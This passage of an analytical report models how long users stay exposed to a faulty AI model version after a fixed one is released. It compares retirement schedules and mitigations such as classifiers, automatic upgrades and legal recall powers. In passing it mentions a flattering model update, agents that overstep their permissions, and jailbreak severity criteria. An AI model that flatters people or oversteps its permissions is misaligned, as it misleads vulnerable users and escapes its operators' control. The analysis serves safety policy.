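19 percent of the original use would have remained until the shutdown. The total exposure is the same as if everyone had stayed for 140 days and then left together.

### The wait before the announcement

About 126 of those 140 full-use days come before the deprecation and the other 14 in the notice period. Use of the model would already have fallen by about 73 percent when Anthropic announced the retirement.

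Varying the announcement date and notice period leads to the same conclusion. If Anthropic had announced the retirement on the day Sonnet 4.6 came out, with the same 61 days' notice, exposure would have been about 51 full-use days. If it had kept its actual announcement date but given 180 days' notice, exposure would have risen only to about 156. With both a release-day announcement and 180 days' notice, exposure would still have fallen to 112.

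Cutting a day from *A* has the same effect as cutting a day from *N*, because the formula depends only on their sum. The wait before the announcement still matters more because it was nearly four times as long.

Anthropic could not have cut the wait to zero without breaking its promise not to retire Sonnet 4.5 before 29 September 2026. A notice period of 61 days from 17 February would have ended on 19 April, when about 70 percent of the use would still have been on the model. Retiring the model on 29 September, the earliest date the promise allowed, would have meant an exposure of about 126 full-use days. Most of the wait therefore came from the promise of a year's availability, not from a slow announcement.

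The wait also explains nearly all the variation between Anthropic's recent retirements. This table uses the dates Anthropic gives for each model, the release of the next model in the same line, and the same 120-day half-life:

| Old model | Next model in the line | Wait before announcement (*A*) | Notice (*N*) | Share left at retirement | Exposure (full-use days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Haiku 4.5 | 65 days | 62 days | 48% | 90 |
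| Claude Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 | 193 days | 61 days | 23% | 133 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 4.5 | 197 days | 62 days | 22% | 134 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | 225 days | 61 days | 19% | 140 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 | 252 days | 62 days | 16% | 145 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | 291 days | 60 days | 13% | 150 |

OpenAI waited longer with GPT-4o. It released GPT-5 in August 2025 and deprecated the last two main GPT-4o snapshots 433 days later.

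### How much the half-life matters

The 120-day half-life is the weakest number in the example. Here is how the Sonnet 4.5 results change with it:

| Half-life | Share left after 286 days | Actual calendar | Announced on release day, 61 days' notice | Actual announcement, 180 days' notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days | Almost none | 22 | 20 | 22 |
| 30 days | 0.1% | 43 | 33 | 43 |
| 60 days | 4% | 83 | 44 | 86 |
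| 120 days | 19% | 140 | 51 | 156 |
| 240 days | 44% | 195 | 56 | 239 |
| Nobody leaves early | 100% | 286 | 61 | 405 |

(The last three columns are in full-use days.)

If customers leave an old version as quickly as Menlo Ventures' figures suggest, the retirement schedule makes almost no difference, because nearly all of them have left long before the version is retired. The schedule accounts for most of the exposure when customers leave slowly. To estimate how much an earlier announcement would help, a developer would need to know how long half of its own customers take to leave, which it could calculate from its request logs.

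### When some customers never leave early

A constant rate is a convenient assumption but probably wrong, because some customers leave a pinned version quickly and others rarely leave until they have to. Security patching shows this pattern. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) analysed more than a billion records of software flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. In 2025, 35 percent of cases were still open 28 days after the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed the flaw. Had cases kept closing at that rate, only about 1 percent would have been open after four months, but there was a long tail of about 9 percent with no prospect of closing soon.

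The evidence is mixed. *Characterizing Dependency Update Practice Of NPM, PyPI and Cargo Packages* (Rahman, Zahan and colleagues, 2024) measured how long open-source packages kept using vulnerable code after a fix was available. An exponential distribution, which a constant rate produces, fitted the times best. The standard deviation and mean of an exponential distribution are equal. They were close for the Python packages (425 and 436 days) but not for the JavaScript ones (684 and 962 days).

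For AI models, Kim's finding that most of the remaining projects moved only after the shutdown suggests a group of holdouts. Suppose that 80 percent of use leaves with a half-life of 30 days, and the other 20 percent stays until retirement. Under Sonnet 4.5's calendar:

*E* = 0.8 × 43 + 0.2 × 286 ≈ 92 full-use days

Exposure is a third lower than in the original example because most customers leave early, although about as much use is left at the shutdown. The holdouts account for over 60 percent of the exposure. Raising the notice period to 180 days adds 24 full-use days of exposure, compared with 16 in the original example, because the holdouts don't leave during the extra time. An announcement on release day with 61 days' notice would cut exposure to 38 full-use days.

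Total exposure would change little if customers rushed to leave once they heard about the retirement, which is the other common worry about assuming a constant rate. In the 120-day example, exposure would fall from 140 to 126 if everyone left on the day of the announcement, and rise to 143 if nobody left during the notice period. The effect is small because little of the original use is left by the announcement.

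### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts exposure from the day the fixed version comes out, so it excludes the time the developer needs to find the fault, train a new model and test it. Everyone is exposed during that time, so each day of it adds one full-use day. The last day of Sonnet 4.5's notice period added only about 0.19. Finishing a fix one day sooner would have reduced exposure about five times as much as shortening the notice period by a day.

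The formula also treats all use as equally risky. Imagine that a tenth of the use accounts for half the possible harm, and that its owners wait until retirement because they have to certify each new model. If the rest leaves with a 120-day half-life, exposure weighted by harm is:

0.5 × 286 + 0.5 × 140 = 213

That is 50% higher than the unweighted figure in the original example. These shares are invented, but Microsoft's advice to upgrade high-risk applications manually makes the pattern plausible. The pattern could also reverse if businesses with the most to lose from a fault upgraded first.

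Other platforms retire the model later. Bedrock will run Sonnet 4.5 until 8 April 2027. With the same half-life, exposure there would be about 157 full-use days, and a customer who stayed until retirement would go 415 days without the fix.

Customers who leave the old model don't always get the full fix, either. Some move to another company's model, which may have the same fault, and others move to a newer version that only reduces it. OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 update cut poor responses in difficult mental health conversations by 65 percent. If a fix is that effective, the 89 full-use days saved by announcing the retirement on release day are equivalent to about 58 days with a complete fix.

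The formula counts only the usage at the time the fix came out, so it leaves out any later growth in requests to the old model from customers who are still using it.

### How this compares with ordinary software

Most programs include other people's code, and each borrowed piece is called a dependency. Datadog's *State of DevSecOps* (2026) found that the median dependency was 278 days behind its latest major version, up from 215 days a year earlier. The lag was 492 days for Java. Services updated less than once a month had a longer lag (295 days) than those updated daily (172 days).

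It is a coincidence that Datadog's 278 days is so close to the 286 days between Sonnet 4.6's release and Sonnet 4.5's retirement. Datadog measured how old the code in use was in January 2026, whether or not the missing updates fixed anything dangerous. The 286 days are the longest a customer on Anthropic's API could have gone without the newer model, and the average in the example is about half that.

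Figures for security fixes are a closer match. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* summarises Verizon's annual report on data breaches, which covers more than 13,000 organisations. These organisations took a median of 43 days to patch a flaw fully, up from 32 the year before. But they fully fixed only 26 percent of the critical flaws on CISA's list, so the median presumably leaves out flaws that were still open.

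Rahman and colleagues' measure is the closest to exposure because it counts the days a package used vulnerable code while a fix was available. The average was 366 days for Rust packages, 436 for Python and 962 for JavaScript. In the Sonnet 4.5 example, exposure would be only 173 full-use days even if Anthropic never retired the model. But the package averages may be too high for a fair comparison, since the data don't seem to include packages that took a fix immediately.

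The biggest difference is that a library's developers can't switch off copies running on customers' own computers. Kim therefore calls retiring a hosted model a harsher kind of deprecation. Datadog found that 10 percent of services run on at least one version of a programming language or its supporting software that its makers no longer maintain, and those services still work. The longest exposure among the JavaScript packages was 4,295 days, or nearly 12 years. Retirement prevents such long exposures for AI models, at least on platforms that follow the developer's retirement dates.

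Makers of conventional software can often repair an old version without changing much else. When a security flaw affected four generations of Vite, a tool for building websites, its maintainers released a separate fix for each one, so a business on the oldest could install a small update and stay on that generation. By contrast, a customer who wanted Sonnet 4.6's better resistance to prompt injection had to accept the model's other changes and test for them.

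## What could shorten the delay, and at what cost?

Developers could remove much of the delay by announcing an old model's retirement on the day they release the fixed version. More applications would break, however, because fewer customers would have switched versions by the shutdown. Other measures break fewer applications, but most of them work only for certain faults or make more work for the developer.

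### Correcting the old model

An AI developer could repair the old version, as Vite's maintainers did. It would train the old weights a little further to remove the fault and release the result as a new snapshot of the same model. Customers would keep roughly the same prices, settings and writing style, so they would have less to retest.

OpenAI has released newer snapshots of some small audio models, though it didn't describe them as safety fixes. When it deprecated the March 2025 snapshot of `gpt-4o-mini-transcribe`, which turns speech into text, it recommended the December 2025 snapshot of the same model. But it deprecated that one too 37 days later, so a customer who followed the advice gained only that much extra time before having to move again.

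OpenAI also updated GPT-5 in October 2025 to improve ChatGPT's responses to people in distress. Its retirement list includes only one dated snapshot of the main GPT-5 model, from August 2025. Customers who had pinned that snapshot apparently had no dated version of GPT-5 with the October update to move to.

Easier testing could greatly reduce exposure if it led customers to move sooner. In the Sonnet 4.5 example, cutting the half-life from 120 to 30 days reduces exposure from 140 to 43 full-use days without changing the retirement dates.

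However, a small update can have big side effects. The overly flattering version of GPT-4o released in April 2025 was an update to an existing model. Customers would still need to run their tests, even if they expected to find fewer problems.

Each old version would also need its own training, safety tests and servers. Anthropic listed 16 active models in early December 2026. Some, such as Fable 5 and Mythos 5, share the same weights, but a fault in all 16 could still need a dozen or more separate corrections. This option makes most sense for a serious fault in one widely used version.

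### Announcing the retirement on release day

At least once, OpenAI has deprecated a model on the same date as its replacement's snapshot. On 14 April 2025, it deprecated GPT-4.5-preview and recommended GPT-4.1, giving customers three months to switch. Customers had less reason to expect GPT-4.5 to last long because it was only a preview.

Anthropic has tried the weaker measure of deprecating a model without setting a retirement date. It deprecated Claude Mythos Preview on 9 June 2026, the day it released Mythos 5, but still hadn't set a date by early December. Customers know that the model will be retired but have no deadline to plan for.

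For Sonnet 4.5, a release-day announcement would have cut exposure by nearly two-thirds but would have broken Anthropic's promise of a year's availability. Developers could keep such a promise in general but exempt versions with serious safety faults, as long as they told customers about the exemption before anyone built on the model.

The other drawback is that nobody has much experience with the replacement on its release day. Three days after Anthropic deprecated Mythos Preview, a US government order forced the company to take the successor, Mythos 5, offline. Anthropic's other models stayed available, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). If Anthropic had switched off Mythos Preview when it released Mythos 5, the preview's users would have had neither model.

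A milder measure is to close the old version to new customers. Under an earlier Microsoft policy, finished models stayed available to everyone for at least 12 months, then to existing customers only for another six. This stops new businesses from building on the faulty version, but it doesn't move existing customers to the fixed one.

### Upgrading customers automatically

Google already sends some requests for retired models to newer ones, and Azure customers can choose automatic upgrades. A developer could use either method soon after releasing a fix, instead of waiting for the old model to retire.

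Suppose that Anthropic had upgraded everyone from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 after 30 days, except for a fifth of the use whose owners opted out and stayed until retirement. If the rest left with a 120-day half-life until the upgrade, exposure would be:

0.8 × 28 + 0.2 × 286 ≈ 80 full-use days

Without the automatic upgrade, the figure would be 169 instead of 80. Customers who opted out account for 57 of the 80, so the result depends heavily on who they are. Microsoft's advice would encourage customers with the riskiest applications to opt out. If they did, the upgrade misses the people who most need it.

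The main drawback of automatic upgrades, as with Google's rerouting, is that they may move a business to a model it hasn't tested. They therefore work better between similar snapshots than between generations, and would combine well with corrected snapshots.

### Protecting the old version in the meantime

An outer safeguard can protect pinned customers at once, and Anthropic has set out when it would add one urgently. After the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic proposed scoring a jailbreak on four criteria:

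- how much capability it gives an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to use
- how easily others could find it

Anthropic says it will start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels 24 hours a day.

Harmless users bear some of the burden. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably benign, because this "safety margin" makes it harder to get dangerous ones through. A wider margin protects better but interrupts more ordinary work. Even with a wide margin, filters do little to fix flattery and similar faults.

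On 30 October, OpenAI added an automatic review to its Agents API, in which a model approves or denies certain tool and permission requests based on the conversation's intent and the risk. Unlike the asynchronous check that OpenAI released with GPT-6 Astra, this review can stop a harmful action before the agent takes it. But customers have to turn it on in their code, so a business that has forgotten about its application won't get this protection either. OpenAI would reach more people by making the review the default for models known to overstep.

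### Warning the software

Retirement e-mails can go to a contractor who left years ago. Warnings sent to the software itself might reach whoever runs it now.

A user of OpenAI's forum asked for something like this in *Expose Model Deprecation Dates Through the API*. The user had pinned a model for each feature and wanted a program to check the retirement dates automatically. OpenAI's API now provides those dates. OpenAI's *List models* defines `shutdown_date` as an optional field, which is empty (`null`) until OpenAI announces a shutdown. A simplified entry for GPT-5 would look like this:

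```
{"id": "gpt-5-2025-08-07", "shutdown_date": "2026-12-11"}
```

A business can check the list every night and alert its engineers when a model it uses has less than, say, 90 days left. A date attached to each model name is also harder to misread than an e-mail. The customer who started the thread *Clarification needed* had received a notice that GPT-5 would shut down on 10 December, a day before the date in OpenAI's documentation, and couldn't tell whether the notice covered the alias `gpt-5-mini` as well as the snapshot.

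But the field doesn't help during the long wait before a shutdown is announced, when most of the exposure builds up. It also doesn't show whether a newer version fixes a safety fault. Developers could add a second field on the day they release a fix, naming the fault and the corrected version. This would take very little effort and wouldn't commit them to a shutdown date.

Providers can also send warnings with each reply, using two headers (short labels) defined by internet standards, `Deprecation` and `Sunset`. Anthropic's Python library can show a warning when a program requests a deprecated model, but the list of deprecated models is stored in the library, so a business with an old copy may not see the warning. All these warnings help only if someone writes code that reads them or checks the logs where they appear.

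A brief planned outage is harder to ignore. Weeks before the real shutdown, the developer switches the old model off for an hour or so and then turns it back on. GitHub did the same with account passwords in summer 2021, before it permanently stopped accepting them from programs that upload and download code. The owners of forgotten applications found out while there was still time to fix them.

Kim's data gives some reason to expect short planned outages to work for AI models. Fixes surged just after three of Anthropic's shutdowns, so errors do get attention. But some programs hide errors or simply try again later, and their owners might miss a short outage. An outage would also do real damage to any application someone was relying on at the time. Developers should publish the times in advance and start with outages of a few minutes.

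### How short should the notice be?

A long notice period leaves the fault in use, while a short one breaks applications whose owners haven't moved. This table shows both effects, assuming that the developer announces the retirement on the day it releases the fix and that use leaves with a 120-day half-life:

| Notice | Exposure (full-use days) | Original use still on the model at shutdown |
|---|---|---|
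| None | 0 | 100% |
| 14 days | 13 | 92% |
| 30 days | 28 | 84% |
| 61 days | 51 | 70% |
| 180 days | 112 | 35% |
| 365 days | 152 | 12% |

Whether shorter notice is worth it depends on how a day with the fault compares with a day of outage. Take a cut from 61 days to 14. It saves 38 full-use days of exposure but leaves another 22 percent of the original use on the model at the shutdown. If each of those applications stayed broken for 39 days, the median delay in Kim's study, the extra outage would be:

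0.22 × 39 ≈ 8.6 full-use days

The shorter notice would then be worthwhile if a day with the fault did more than about a quarter as much harm as a day without the application (8.6 / 38 ≈ 0.23). The 39-day figure includes projects nobody was using, and owners of important software would surely fix theirs faster. But rushed customers might choose a poor replacement.

The answer also depends on the application. Removing flattery from a model would not justify breaking a program that uses it to sort invoices. But in a companion chatbot used by people with delusions, a day of flattery could easily do more harm than a day offline, although suddenly losing the chatbot could also hurt some users.

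The trade-off is worse when the application protects people. If a moderation service can't reach its model, it may let every comment through or block them all, depending on how its programmers handled errors. Kim found programs that hid such failures from their users, so it might be a while before anyone notices.

This happened on a small scale in June 2026. Anthropic had given Mythos 5 to a few trusted organisations that used it to defend computer systems, and they lost access because of the US order, which was meant to stop hackers. The government approved its return for some US organisations after two weeks. Others, including foreign partners, were still waiting at the end of the month.

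Developers could reduce the conflict by setting a short notice period for everyone and granting extensions to businesses that show they need one. OpenAI could use its dedicated capacity to provide these extensions. Developers could also publish how much notice they will give for faults of each severity. OpenAI doesn't state a threshold for its safety exception, so customers can't plan for it. Anthropic's four criteria for jailbreaks are a useful model, but flattery needs different criteria, such as how badly it affects people and whether they can notice it.

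### Has any developer withdrawn an API model early for safety?

No developer is known to have used a safety exception to withdraw a model from its API early. Anthropic's retirement policy states its 60-day minimum without exceptions.

The closest case is the sudden suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but Anthropic suspended them under a legal order that it objected to. The company had tested the reported jailbreak and found that weaker models, including some of its own, could identify the same software vulnerabilities.

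OpenAI gave `chatgpt-4o-latest` the ordinary three months' notice, even though one of its own researchers was publicly criticising GPT-4o as unsafe, as VentureBeat reported.

OpenAI has acted faster when no outside customer depended on the model. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access to an internal model after seeing failures that its existing tests had missed. OpenAI built new tests, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and then restored limited access. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that the company also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

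Both decisions had downsides for OpenAI, but neither broke a customer's software. This suggests that developers should look hardest for these faults before release, because withdrawing a model gets much harder once businesses have built on it.

### What the law can compel

The European Union has the clearest power to intervene. Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", ask a provider to restrict the availability of a general-purpose model, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can also ask the provider to reduce a risk if its own evaluation of the model has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk (roughly, a risk of large-scale harm across the EU).

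The power took effect on 2 August 2026. The EU amended the Act that summer, but the current text shows no change to this article. The Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply with a request up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission's AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments that address the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. If an old snapshot has a fault, the provider could offer to retire the snapshot by a set date or add a filter until then.

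The article doesn't require a developer to withdraw a model just because a safer one exists. A tendency to flatter might count as a systemic risk in a model with hundreds of millions of users, but that would be harder to argue than the risk of help with biological weapons. The process could also take time. According to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, the Commission has drafted detailed rules for evaluating models, including how to select independent experts, and for the proceedings that lead to fines.

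Providers also have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line with the Act. OpenAI will have shut down the last main GPT-4o snapshots by then, though Microsoft plans to keep serving fine-tuned versions until October 2027.

The United States showed in June that it can act much faster, but it did so using export-control law, which was designed for another purpose. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and had to comply immediately. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

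Export controls would be a poor way to remove a model that flatters or misleads everyone, because they restrict who may use a technology. This order barred only foreign nationals, so a developer that could check nationality might have kept serving Americans.

The order ended after 18 days. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the decision to relax the controls. Anthropic had complained that the government gave it only verbal evidence and that, under the same standard, no developer could release new models. But it said governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in statute.

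Other US powers apply to models less directly. The Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete models built on improperly obtained data, as in its 2021 settlement with the photo app Everalbum. That remedy punishes a company for how it got the data, regardless of whether a safer version of the model exists.

Up to the end of 2025, the UK had no general AI law with a recall power, and its AI Security Institute tested models by agreement with their developers. The communications regulator, Ofcom, can ask a court to restrict access to some online services under the Online Safety Act 2023. That power applies to services such as social networks and search engines, so it isn't designed to make a developer retire one model version.

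### When is it defensible to keep selling an older version?

One argument for letting customers choose when to switch models is that it is hard to build a model that is better at everything. Willison (2025) quotes Ted Sanders of OpenAI explaining why the company wasn't yet deprecating o3-mini after releasing o4-mini. Sanders said it is impossible to prevent a new model from doing worse on some uses, especially when customers have tuned their prompts to the old one. OpenAI wanted to see whether most developers would switch happily, and generally didn't want to force them to change models every few months. It waited another year before announcing o3-mini's retirement.

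Customers also know things about their own uses of a model that the developer doesn't. Evertz and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 catches fewer hateful tweets than GPT-4, and a business that uses GPT-4 for this task may have found the same. Moving that business to the model its developer considers safer would make people less safe. Even an urgent switch may need checks. Greenberg Traurig advised companies that lost Fable 5 to consider their validation procedures, promises to customers and industry rules before moving to another model.

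The argument for requiring developers to withdraw old model versions is that keeping them available can endanger people who had no say in the decision. A business can accept a risk to its own files, but it can't fairly accept, on a distressed user's behalf, the risk that a chatbot will encourage a delusion. The user probably doesn't know which version is replying. Other businesses keep selling old goods after safer designs appear, but they usually can't replace every item already in customers' homes. An AI developer can replace a hosted model for all its customers.

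Under US product liability law, a company's liability often depends on whether a safer design was available when it sold the product, so courts compare a car sold in 2024 with the designs of 2024. A hosted model has no single date of sale because the developer runs it again for each request. Plaintiffs could argue that courts should compare it with the safer models available on the day of the request. The argument is untested, and courts haven't settled whether a model counts as a product.

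A duty to withdraw an older model version is easier to defend if it applies only when the developer has good evidence of a serious fault, the newer version clearly reduces it, no safeguard outside the model deals with it, and the harm falls on people who didn't choose the model. A duty to withdraw every version as soon as a safer one appears would be too broad. Almost every release improves some safety score, so customers would be migrating constantly, sometimes to a model with worse faults than the one they left.

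Outside those cases, selling the old version seems defensible if customers know what they are keeping. OpenAI had evidence by October 2025 that the updated GPT-5 handled sensitive conversations much better than GPT-4o. When it added GPT-4o to its retirement list a year later, the entry gave the dates and the recommended replacement but not that comparison. A company running a companion chatbot on GPT-4o needed that information far more than one using it to sort invoices, and could have used the information long before the deadline.

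Developers could also treat those two companies differently. OpenAI already separated two groups of users when it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT but not from the API. It could have changed its terms then to bar companion apps from using GPT-4o, while letting companies that sort invoices keep using it until January. To enforce such a rule, OpenAI would have to find out what its customers use the model for, and some of them would object.
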